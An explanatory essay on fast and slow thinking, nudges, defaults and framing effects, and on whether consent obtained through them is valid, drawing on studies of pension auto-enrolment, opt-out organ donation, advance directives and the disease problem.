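# Nudges, Fast Thinking and Consent

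## Fast thinking, nudges and consent: the basic ideas

A nudge is a feature of how someone presents a choice that predictably shifts what people choose, without removing any option or making one much more costly. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and the usual explanation of nudges is that they act on the first and bypass the second. That explanation raises a moral question. People's agreement makes many things permissible, from surgery to the sharing of personal data, but it is not obvious that it can do so when someone obtains it by bypassing the person's deliberation.

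A surgeon's description of an operation can involve fast thinking, a nudge and consent all at once. In *Nudge*, the book that gave the subject its name, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) describe a patient with serious heart disease who is considering an operation. Her doctor can tell her either that 90 in 100 patients are alive five years later or that 10 in 100 are dead, and both statements are true. Most people find the first comforting and the second alarming, so a patient who would accept the operation after hearing the first may refuse it after hearing the second. Doctors react in the same way, recommending the operation more often when they hear the survival figure. Psychologists call this reaction fast thinking because the patient feels comfort or alarm before she has reasoned about the figures. The wording is a nudge because it steers her while leaving her free to refuse, and it bears on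 consent because the surgeon may not operate until she agrees.

### Two kinds of thinking

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) brought the distinction to a wide public, using the labels System 1 and System 2, which he took from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little or no effort and no feeling of control. It covers reading a word on a billboard, hearing hostility in a voice and knowing that 2 + 2 = 4. System 2 covers mental work that takes attention, such as multiplying 17 by 24, comparing two washing machines or checking a complicated argument. A good practical test of the difference is whether a task interferes with another that takes attention. An experienced driver can hold a conversation on an empty road, but nobody should try to multiply 17 by 24 while turning across dense traffic, because both tasks draw on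 the same limited supply of attention.

Fast thinking can be good thinking. Some of it is inborn, and some comes from long practice, as when a chess master sees a strong move at a glance. Kahneman writes about the two systems as if they were people with different temperaments, but he warns that they are "fictitious characters" and that no single part of the brain houses either. Saying that System 2 does a calculation is shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic takes effort, suffers from distraction and comes with dilated pupils.

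Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, offer a stricter account, partly in reply to critics who dispute that there are two kinds of thinking. They prefer the terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing to the "System" labels that Stanovich helped to popularise, because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism where there are many. They define Type 2 processing as processing that depends on working memory, the small store in which a person briefly holds and manipulates information, and that lets a person reason about imagined situations while keeping them separate from the real one. Type 1 processing runs on its own and does not need working memory. It is often fast, unconscious and prone to error, but these features do not define it. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to assume that Type 1 processing causes all mistakes or that Type 2 processing is always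 right.

Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich share a "default-interventionist" view of the two kinds of thinking, in which fast processing supplies a default answer and slow processing may then change it. Other psychologists think the two run side by side and compete. In Kahneman's version, System 1 continually produces impressions and impulses, and System 2 mostly adopts them with little or no change. People begin to deliberate when no answer comes to mind, when something surprises them, or when they notice that they are about to make a mistake.

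The bat-and-ball problem shows what happens when they notice nothing. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The number that comes to mind is 10 cents, and it is wrong, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so

*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10, hence 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05.

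The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The psychologist Shane Frederick used the puzzle to study how closely people monitor their first thoughts. More than half of the students who tried it at Harvard, MIT and Princeton answered 10 cents, as did more than 80% at less selective universities. Kahneman infers that these students did not check their answer, since a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the error. He also assumes that the students who got it right thought of 10 cents too, but resisted it. The error rates are weaker evidence for this second claim, because a correct answer does not show what came to mind first.

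### Heuristics and biases

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had been collecting errors of this sort since 1969. They explained many of these errors by heuristics, which are mental shortcuts for reaching a judgment from a few cues. Typically, a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. A bias is a systematic error, one that recurs predictably in particular circumstances.

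One of their questions described Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, picked at random from the population, and asked whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People used resemblance as a heuristic and said librarian, because he sounds more like one. Their bias was to neglect how many librarians and farmers there are. The United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian, so Steve is more likely to be a librarian only if the description fits librarians more than 20 times as often as it fits farmers.

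A judgment is biased only relative to some standard of good judgment. In Steve's case the standard is probability theory. The heart patient violates a different standard: equivalent descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same decision. Thaler and Sunstein explain her lapse much as Kahneman explains mistakes on the bat-and-ball problem. They say people accept a description as given and don't reword it to check whether their answer would change.

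But the two cases differ in a way that matters for consent. Checking the sum gives the price of the ball, while rewording the risk only shows the patient that her reactions conflict, and she must still decide whether to have the operation. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that people skip the rewording partly because they would not know what to make of the contradiction.

### Choice architecture and nudges

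Thaler and Sunstein use the term "choice architecture" for the setting in which people choose, including how the options are ordered and described and which one is preselected. A choice architect is anyone responsible for that setting, such as a cafeteria manager, the designer of a ballot paper or a doctor who explains the treatments available. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any options or changing economic incentives much. *The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) takes this definition as its starting point. For example, putting apples at eye level is a nudge, but taxing chocolate or taking it off the shelf is not.

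Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge is too broad. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) observe in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that, because the definition restricts only "economic" incentives, an electric shock of 10,000 volts would count as a nudge. They follow the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who also exclude influences that add appreciable time, trouble or social sanctions to an option. The definition also covers arrangements that nobody intended, such as the order in which a kitchen happens to set out its dishes. Hansen and Jespersen reserve the word "nudge" for deliberate attempts to influence people, since only these raise a question about what the influencer may do.

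It can be hard to separate giving information from nudging. Schmidt and Engelen hold that merely giving people reasons or facts is not nudging, because it is an old policy tool and does not raise the same ethical worries. But they do count traffic-light labels on food as nudges, which direct shoppers' attention to facts about nutrients. The surgeon's case also involves both, since the survival rate is information and the choice to state it rather than the death rate is the nudge.

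Libertarian paternalism, as Thaler and Sunstein call it, is paternalist because it steers people towards what they would judge to be good for them, and libertarian because it leaves them free to choose otherwise. Nudges can also serve other purposes. Footprints painted on the way to a recycling bin are meant to help the environment, and a shop can nudge customers for profit.

Hansen and Jespersen accept only part of the common claim that nudges work through System 1. They argue that every nudge acts on automatic processing, but that some also engage reflection. A Type 1 nudge changes behaviour without involving reflection, while a Type 2 nudge uses automatic processing to draw a person's attention to something or to influence the premises from which she then reasons. Hansen and Jespersen also divide each type into transparent and non-transparent nudges. A nudge is transparent if the person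 being nudged could reasonably be expected to work out, from the nudge itself, what it is for and how it works.

| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 2 nudge** | A picture of a fly in a urinal, which catches the eye and prompts the user to aim | Describing a treatment by its survival rate to encourage a patient to accept it |
| **Type 1 nudge** | Relaxing music while passengers board an aircraft | Removing the trays from a cafeteria so that diners waste less food |

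People cannot always resist a transparent nudge. A man who notices the fly can ignore it, but the music tends to calm even a passenger who knows why the airline is playing it. Whether a default is transparent can also depend on its setting. Hansen and Jespersen class a printer that prints on both sides by default as transparent, because users are bound to notice, and an opt-out register of organ donors as non-transparent, because few people think about what the register assumes about them.

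The surgeon's wording falls in the cell that Hansen and Jespersen label "manipulation of choice". The patient deliberates, perhaps for days, but the wording has affected how she feels about the premises she reasons from, and she is unlikely to trace that feeling to the wording. Hansen and Jespersen sort nudges more by plausible guesses about psychology than by measurement. They remark that nobody has yet studied the fly's effect in a brain scanner, and they concede that some nudges do not fit neatly into any cell.

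### What makes consent valid

Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts into a patient without consent commits a grave wrong, but the same incision is ordinary medicine if the patient has consented. Some philosophers call this effect moral "magic". *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. The waiver removes one objection to the act but may leave others. For example, a surgeon whose patient has agreed to a facelift still does wrong by performing it while an emergency patient dies next door because no other surgeon is available.

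The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists three conditions for valid consent. The person must be competent, meaning able to make this kind of decision, which rules out unconscious patients and small children. She must be informed about such things as the main risks and the alternatives, though philosophers disagree on whether she must understand these or whether a proper explanation from the doctor is enough. And she must decide voluntarily, sufficiently free from others' control, so agreement under threat does not count.

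Competence and voluntariness come in degrees, and higher stakes require more of both. A nurse drawing blood owes the patient far less explanation than a surgeon proposing to open her chest. Where consent is required, even people who mean well must get it. If a competent Jehovah's Witness refuses a transfusion on religious grounds, doctors may not force one on him, even to save his life.

The heart patient seems to meet the conditions for valid consent. She is an adult of sound mind, nobody has threatened her, and she has heard the true survival rate, from which she could work out the death rate. Yet she might have decided differently if the surgeon had told her the death rate. This could cast doubt on the information condition, if someone who has considered only the survivors has not really grasped the risk, or on voluntariness, if the surgeon chose the wording to get a yes. Bioethicists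 have only recently begun to ask how much such mild manipulation matters. One of their examples is a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis.

Whether the surgeon may choose the reassuring wording is a separate question from whether the patient's agreement then permits the operation. Often only the first question arises. Nobody asks each motorist to consent to new road markings, for example, and most people accept advertising and public health nudges even when the authorities disclose little about them. The standard is stricter in the clinic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people accept smoke-free bar laws although they add to the stigma of smoking, but most would condemn a doctor who mocks a patient's smell to shame him into quitting.

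Where both questions arise, the answers can differ. Suppose the surgeon chooses the reassuring figure because he wants the fee, but the patient has read the statistics and would have agreed whatever he said. He has behaved badly, but her consent is valid. Or suppose he gives the survival rate innocently, and she takes it to mean that nobody dies. He has done nothing underhand, but if valid consent requires understanding, he does not have it. If only the wording was at fault, the patient has grounds to complain about how the surgeon spoke to her, but if her consent was invalid, he has operated on her without permission, and a court may treat that as negligence or even battery.

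## Defaults and consent by inaction

A default is an option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Unlike the heart patient, who agrees to her operation, a person subject to a default may never tell the institution what she wants. Employers deduct pension contributions from workers who have signed nothing, and in some countries surgeons may remove organs from people who never joined a register. Both practices treat inaction as a kind of agreement. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on why people leave defaults in place.

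### How far defaults change choices

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which they pay part of their salary. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled them automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund. Participation was 49% among employees hired in the year before the change and 86% among those hired in the year after, although the earlier group had had longer to join. Many of the new employees kept both the 3% rate and the fund, a combination that very few people had chosen before. Once employees had worked there for a year, the company added 50 cents to each dollar they contributed, up to 6% of pay, so anyone who stayed at 3% gave up a further 1.5% of salary from the employer.

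Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found an even larger gap in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), which compared organ donor registration across Europe. In countries where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% had done so. In countries that counted everyone as a donor unless they objected, the figure ranged from 86% to nearly 100%. These numbers measure different things, since Germany's 12% is the share of people who had signed up, while Austria's 99.98% is the share who had not objected. Johnson and Goldstein therefore ran an online experiment in which everyone answered a question about donating. 42% chose to donate when the default was not to be a donor, compared with 82% when the default was to be one and 79% when there was no default.

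In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, covering nearly 74,000 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 75%. The effect varied considerably between studies and was larger for consumer purchases than for environmental choices.

### Early gains and later results

People who belong to a pension plan do not necessarily have more money at retirement. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. The policies raised saving by 2.6% of income when calculated in the way early research suggested, but Choi and colleagues put the true long-run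 gain at 0.6%.

Part of the difference arises because employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up. Many workers also left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and leavers withdrew 42% of their balances in cash. Earlier work had put acceptance of automatic increases at about 85%, but across 21 plans only 43% of employees let their contributions rise when the first increase was due.

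Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in more than 100 American plans and a British survey. The gains were smaller after 36 months than after 12, though automatic enrolment still made savings less unequal. In a review of the field, Jonathan Reuter adds that people financed some of the extra saving with debt. For many employees, then, the default had more effect on when they began to save than on whether they did. Inaction in the first year is therefore weak evidence that employees who had not signed up were refusing a pension, or that those who had stayed in were committed to one.

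The gap between registration and result is wider in organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out rules raised actual donations by about 16%, far less than they raised registration. In 2019, Adnan Sharif and colleagues compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in donation after death between opt-in and opt-out systems. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence, because countries also differ in their hospitals and in how people die. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2024 by following five countries that had switched to opt-out, and found no increase in donation after the switch. Donation after death is possible only if the person dies in a suitable way in a hospital equipped for transplants, and doctors usually consult the family, who may refuse. Even if relatives know that the person never objected, they may not know whether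 he wanted to donate.

### Why people keep the default

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping the default saves them the effort of filling in a form and working out what they want. They may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Or they may treat it as something they already have, which makes it their reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss.

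The best evidence on effort comes from Afghanistan. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, worked with a telephone company that offered savings accounts to 949 employees. A lottery decided whether each employee started with 5% of salary going into the account or with nothing. Everyone knew about the lottery, so nobody had reason to take the starting rate as the employer's advice. To change the rate, employees needed only to send a text message or speak to the personnel department. Even so, those who started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving two months later. To get the same effect with a financial incentive, the company would have had to add 50 cents to every dollar saved.

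Forgetfulness was not the main reason either. Employees seem to have been put off by the thinking the decision required. When Blumenstock and colleagues reminded 224 employees of their current rate and how to change it, 6 changed it. Of the 469 employees offered personal financial advice, 54 switched, and 47 of those 54 had asked for help calculating what they would save at different rates.

A small cost can hold people in place for months if they put it off. Blumenstock and colleagues model this as follows. Changing the rate costs an employee *c* in effort at the time and brings a benefit *v* later, and she gives everything in the future only a fraction *β* of the weight she gives the present. She values switching today at *βv* − *c* and switching next week at *βv* − *βc*. If *v* = 10, *c* = 8 and *β* = 0.7, then

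switching today is worth 7 − 8 = −1, and switching next week is worth 7 − 5.6 = 1.4.

So she decides to do it next week. When next week comes, she faces the same trade-off and puts it off again. Employees who showed more of this "present bias" in a test with real money were more likely to stay at their starting rate. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* also links present bias to passivity in American plans, though mainly under automatic enrolment. Where workers had to sign up, financial literacy mattered more. On this account, people keep a default because deliberating takes effort, not because they react to it automatically.

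Dinner and colleagues looked for the reference-point effect with light bulbs. Participants imagined that a builder had fitted their renovated house with one kind of bulb and was offering to swap it for another without charging for labour. They could choose cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs or efficient fluorescent ones that cost six times as much. When the builder had fitted fluorescent bulbs, 20% of participants chose incandescent ones, compared with 44% when he had fitted incandescent bulbs.

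Dinner and colleagues explain the difference by the order in which people think of reasons. Someone who already has incandescent bulbs first thinks of what is good about them and what is wrong with the alternative. Thinking of these reasons makes the opposing ones harder to recall, so she ends up with more reasons for the default. The lists participants wrote fitted this account. In a further experiment, Dinner and colleagues told people which reasons to list first. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people began with reasons for it, but by only 7 points, which could have been chance, when they began with reasons against it.

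The participants had thought about the choice, and those who took longer kept the default as often as those who decided quickly. But the experiment was a weak test of the other two explanations, effort and implied advice. Swapping the bulbs took no work, and Dinner and colleagues tested for perceived advice mainly by asking people whether they had chosen an option because the builder seemed to want it. People may follow a hint without realizing it, or may not want to admit it.

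Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested the recommendation account in 2006. They asked some participants to choose a default for organ donation as if they were policymakers, and those who favoured donation were more likely to make it the default. Other participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen and guessed the policymaker's views. They took an opt-out rule as a sign that the policymaker thought people ought to donate. McKenzie and colleagues found similar inferences about pension plans. The inference is sensible if people who set defaults usually favour them. A later replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, added a group who saw no default. This group also drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes, and these seemed closer to the conclusions people drew from a "not enrolled" default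 than from an "enrolled" one. An employer who enrols people automatically therefore appears to express more of an opinion than one who waits for them to sign up.

*Nudgeability* (De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) describes experiments in which a preselected set of university courses attracted more students when they knew that the administration had chosen it. This suggests that defaults can work even when people notice them, and most studies find that telling people about a default does little to weaken it. In the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults had larger effects when people could take them as advice or as the status quo, but ease did not clearly predict the size of the effect. The Afghan lottery shows that a default can have a large effect even when people cannot infer advice from it, so the causes probably differ between settings, and several may operate in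 the same person.

### One enrolment figure, several explanations

Suppose three firms each hire 1,000 people and enrol them in a pension at 3% of pay. At each firm, 140 people opt out and 860 stay, of whom 490 would have signed up anyway. The default is therefore responsible for the other 370. All three firms have the 86% participation rate that Madrian and Shea found, but the 370 stayed for different reasons at each firm.

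| | Why the 370 stay | What would lead them to leave | Have they agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | They never read the letter and do not know about the deduction | Learning of it | No |
| **Firm B** | They know and would rather have the pay, but keep putting off the form | An easier way to opt out | Doubtful |
| **Firm C** | They know, and think the firm picked 3% because it suits people like them | Learning that the firm had another reason | Yes, if the firm has not misled them |

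The workers in Firm A have not agreed to anything, because a person cannot accept an offer she has never heard of. Firm C's workers have made a decision, like a diner who orders what the waiter suggests. Their agreement is open to challenge if the firm chose 3% to limit its own matching payments and let them believe it had another reason.

Firm B is harder to judge. If opting out takes one minute, the firm can fairly say that a worker who never does it cannot mind very much. Choukhmane estimates that a switching cost of about $250 would be enough to explain the behaviour of real savers, which is less than earlier estimates but more than most people would call trivial. The procrastinator in the Afghan model also intends to switch, so her inaction conflicts with her own plan. In 2002, James Choi, David Laibson, Brigitte Madrian and Andrew Metrick reported that of every 100 employees at an American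 firm, 68 said they were saving too little and 24 planned to raise their contributions within a few months, but only 3 did, so the inaction of the other 97 did not show that they were content.

People with less money may also be more likely to put things off. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes a firm that matched only contributions above 12%, so staying at the 12% default was probably a poor choice. Employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than their contribution rate would predict. Low-paid workers may have stayed because they find such decisions harder to face.

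Someone affected by the reference point fits none of the three firms. She knows about the pension, has thought about it and prefers to stay in, but she would have preferred to stay out if she had started outside it. She has agreed to the pension in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear how much we can infer from her agreement about what she wants, as with the heart patient who hears only the survival rate.

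Why people keep a default matters for policy as well as for consent. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, show that the best default contribution rate depends on whether people keep it because of the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention or anchoring. Enrolment figures alone don't show which reason applies. To find out, the employer has to change one thing at a time, such as sending a plain notice or shortening the form, and see who opts out.

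People can also come to endorse a default that they never chose. After six months, Blumenstock and colleagues ended the matching payments and asked every employee to decide actively whether to keep saving. 45% continued, and participation was 25% higher among those who had been randomly assigned to start at 5%. Those who continued consented from then on, but this does not show that they had consented during the previous six months. The experience of saving may have changed their minds.

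### When silence is consent

Silence can express consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons's *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976) lists the conditions for the board's silence to count as consent. The members must know that the chairman is asking for their consent. They must have a reasonable and definite period in which to object, and know when it ends. Objecting must be fairly easy and must not have terrible consequences for them.

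An opt-out donor register could meet these conditions. If the government wrote to every adult, explained the rule and enclosed a simple form, a person who understood the letter and threw the form away might well have consented. But many people do not know that their silence counts as consent, or have avoided thinking about their own death, which puts them in the position of Firm A's or Firm B's workers. Even for the smaller matter of website tracking, European Union law does not accept a pre-ticked box as consent. England's opt-out law, in force since 2020, uses the term "deemed" consent and exempts children, people who have lived in the country for less than a year and people who lacked the capacity to understand the rule. These exemptions make sense if silence counts as consent only when a person could have known that it would, but they do not ensure that everybody else knew.

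Defenders of presumed consent can reply that they are predicting what people who leave no instructions would have wanted. Michael Gill argues in *Presumed Consent, Autonomy, and Organ Donation* (2004) that any rule for these people will make mistakes, either taking organs they wanted to keep or leaving organs they wanted to donate. If 70 of every 100 would have liked to donate, an opt-in rule goes against the wishes of 70 and an opt-out rule against the wishes of 30. Gill holds that taking organs from someone who did not want to donate is no worse than failing to take them from someone who did, so the state should choose the rule that makes fewer mistakes.

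A critic can accept the figures and deny that the two mistakes are equally bad. A surgeon who leaves a willing donor's body alone has frustrated a wish to help, but one who removes a kidney against the dead person's wishes has done something that normally needs permission. Similarly, most people might be glad to lend a neighbour their ladder, but this does not entitle him to take one from someone's shed without asking.

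In *Opt-out Organ Donation Without Presumptions* (2012), Ben Saunders argues that consent is something a person does rather than an attitude she has, so nobody can presume it from her likely wishes. He still supports opt-out donation, but thinks its defenders have chosen the wrong justification. In earlier work he borrowed David Estlund's idea of "normative consent", on which a person's failure to consent may not matter if it would be wrong of her to refuse. Since organs can save several lives and are of no further use to the dead, perhaps people ought to donate them, and the state may take them unless someone objects. Others may deny that this duty exists, or that the state may enforce it on someone's body. If the duty does exist, it is unclear why an objector should be able to escape it by opting out. A defender could answer that taking organs despite a person's deep religious or personal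 objections would be a worse wrong than losing a few donors.

Saunders's approach has the advantage of describing honestly what a silent person has done. If the justification is consent, the state must show that people knew the rule and found it easy to object, so low awareness defeats the claim. Ignorance matters less if the justification is a duty to help, though the right to object is still of little use to someone who has never heard of it. A pension default is easier to defend on either ground, because the money remains the worker's and she can leave when she notices the deduction, whereas a dead donor cannot change his mind.

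### Advance directives

An advance directive tells doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer speak for herself. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real directives to 132 people with incurable lung disease or cancers of the chest. One version had comfort-oriented care already marked, along with refusals of treatments such as feeding tubes. A second had life-extending care marked, and a third left everything blank. Patients could cross out any marked choice and initial another. Among those who completed the form, 77% chose comfort when it was the default, 61% when nothing was marked and 43% when life extension was the default.

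A researcher then telephoned the patients, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 wanted to reconsider. One returned a new form that changed only who would make decisions on the patient's behalf, and the other never returned one, so no one replaced a choice about care. Patients were equally satisfied whichever form they had received. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care.

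That is a plausible reading, but the telephone call was a weak test of it. By then the patients had signed a legal document in front of two witnesses or a notary, and replacing it meant repeating those formalities, so their earlier answer had become the default. If patients had learned before signing how the forms differed, they might have chosen differently. The initial effect is also hard to attribute to one cause. The nurse had told patients that their form would be chosen at random. As in the Afghan lottery, this should have made the marked option look less like medical advice, but the patients did not yet know how the forms differed.

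The main result has held up. In a larger trial led by Halpern, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), 264 patients returned valid forms, and the shares choosing comfort were 64%, 49% and 38%. The forms made no detectable difference to how long patients lived outside hospital, their quality of life or where they died. Defaults also influenced the choices of Chinese cancer patients in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*. Urging people to think harder may not be enough to uncover a settled preference. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, hospital patients encouraged to deliberate chose much the same as those who had to answer at once.

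Any of these patients who did nothing had no directive, and everyone who completed one read it, signed it and could alter it. This makes the directive much better evidence of consent than an empty entry in a donor register. But a doctor will consult it as a record of how an unconscious patient wanted to be treated. The gap between the two default groups in the larger trial implies that at least a quarter of patients would have left the opposite instruction, or none, if given the other form. Halpern, quoted in *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), suggests planning care around patients' broader goals and values instead of relying on forms that ask about particular treatments.

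## Framing the same facts as gains or losses

A frame changes only the wording, as when the heart patient's surgeon gives the survival rate instead of the death rate. It doesn't change what happens to a person who does nothing, as a default does. When the wording affects what people choose, psychologists call it a framing effect. They have usually treated it as a mistake, but some now think people are responding sensibly to what the wording suggests.

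### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes, and to assume that the scientific estimates of their effects were exact. One group of 152 students read these options:

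- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

Another 155 students read these:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

In the first group, 72% chose the sure option, Programme A, but only 22% of the second group chose theirs, Programme C. A and C are the same programme, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 survive. The two gambles, B and D, are also the same. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

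A student could reasonably choose either programme, since the gamble also saves 200 people on average. But the students' choice depended on the wording, as did the heart patient's. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman call the rule against this "invariance". They had earlier compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape. Which of two mountains looks taller may depend on where a walker stands, but she should not conclude that their heights change as she moves.

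Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. That gap of 22 percentage points is less than half the gap in the original experiment, but it is reliable. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries also found the effect.

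### The value function

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording helps to set. "Saved" encourages people to compare the outcome with 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" encourages them to compare it with no deaths, so every victim is a loss.

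People also become less sensitive to changes the further they are from the reference point. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on this. For a typical person in their data, the subjective value *v* of an outcome *x* was

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

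The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten as gains or losses grow. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is known as loss aversion.

These numbers come from choices about money, so applying them to the disease problem gives only a rough illustration. The calculation below multiplies each value by its stated probability. It leaves out probability weighting, prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities, although Tversky and Kahneman think this distortion pushes choices in the same direction here.

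| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains** | *v*(200) ≈ 106 | ⅓ × *v*(600) ≈ ⅓ × 278 ≈ 93 |
| **Losses** | *v*(−400) ≈ −439 | ⅔ × *v*(−600) ≈ ⅔ × −627 ≈ −418 |

People prefer the sure option for gains because saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is not worth giving up the 200. They prefer the gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses, because 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths therefore feels less bad than 400 certain deaths. Loss aversion doesn't explain this, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both losses. Without it, the values would be about −195 for the sure option and −186 for the gamble, so the gamble would still be preferred.

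Taken literally, the theory predicts that everyone will choose A over B and D over C. Kühberger points out that about a quarter of people in each group chose the other option, and that the theory gives no way to predict how many will.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) tested framing on a medical decision in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years. Some people read how many of every 100 patients would live, and others read how many would die.

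| | Survival frame | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgery** | 90 live through the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five | 10 die during the operation or recovery, 32 by the end of one year and 66 by the end of five |
| **Radiation** | All live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five | None die during treatment, 23 by the end of one year and 78 by the end of five |
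| **Chose radiation** | 18% of 247 people | 44% of 336 people |

Tversky and Kahneman report that the framing effect was as large among experienced physicians, and among business students who knew statistics, as among patients. They suggest that the immediate danger of surgery seems greater when described as a 10% risk of death than as a fall in survival from 100% to 90%. The value function gives the same result. Per 100 patients, the difference between 90 and 100 survivors is worth about 5, while the difference between 10 deaths and none is worth about 17.

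The study is limited because nobody in it was actually choosing a treatment for lung cancer. It also varied more than the frame. Surgery became more attractive when McNeil and colleagues named the two treatments instead of leaving them anonymous, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at each date. These changes understandably mattered, because someone who learns that a treatment is surgery has learned something about it. The survival and mortality figures seem to differ only in wording, but according to the rival explanations of framing, the wording tells people something too.

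### What a speaker's wording gives away

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still convey different information. People do not choose their words at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice. Sher and McKenzie call this "information leakage". Employees make a similar inference when they take a default as their employer's advice.

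*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. The account's first prediction is that speakers choose frames systematically. In one experiment, people described a research team's record to a manager. They were more likely to mention its successes rather than its failures if they had read that the team was excellent.

Listeners should then notice the pattern. Sher and McKenzie gave people two clear cups, one full of water and one empty, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then put "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but people tended to choose the one that had started full. Listeners treat medical figures similarly. They were more likely to infer that an old treatment had saved fewer patients than a new one when the new one was described as having a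 "50% survival rate" rather than a "50% mortality rate".

These experiments show that people draw inferences from frames, but those inferences might not affect their choices. Leong and colleagues tested this in 2017 by describing a basketball player as having either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". People who read "made" valued the player more highly than people who read "missed", and tended to guess that a typical player makes fewer shots. The researchers then gave these guesses to new participants, along with both of the player's percentages. The new participants had not seen either frame, but they still valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made", so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect.

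If framing works by giving people information about what is normal, it should have less effect on people who already have that information. The wording of a basketball question affected basketball experts much less than others, while a medical frame affected the same experts as much as anyone else. This is good evidence for the theory, since the medical result rules out that the experts were just harder to influence.

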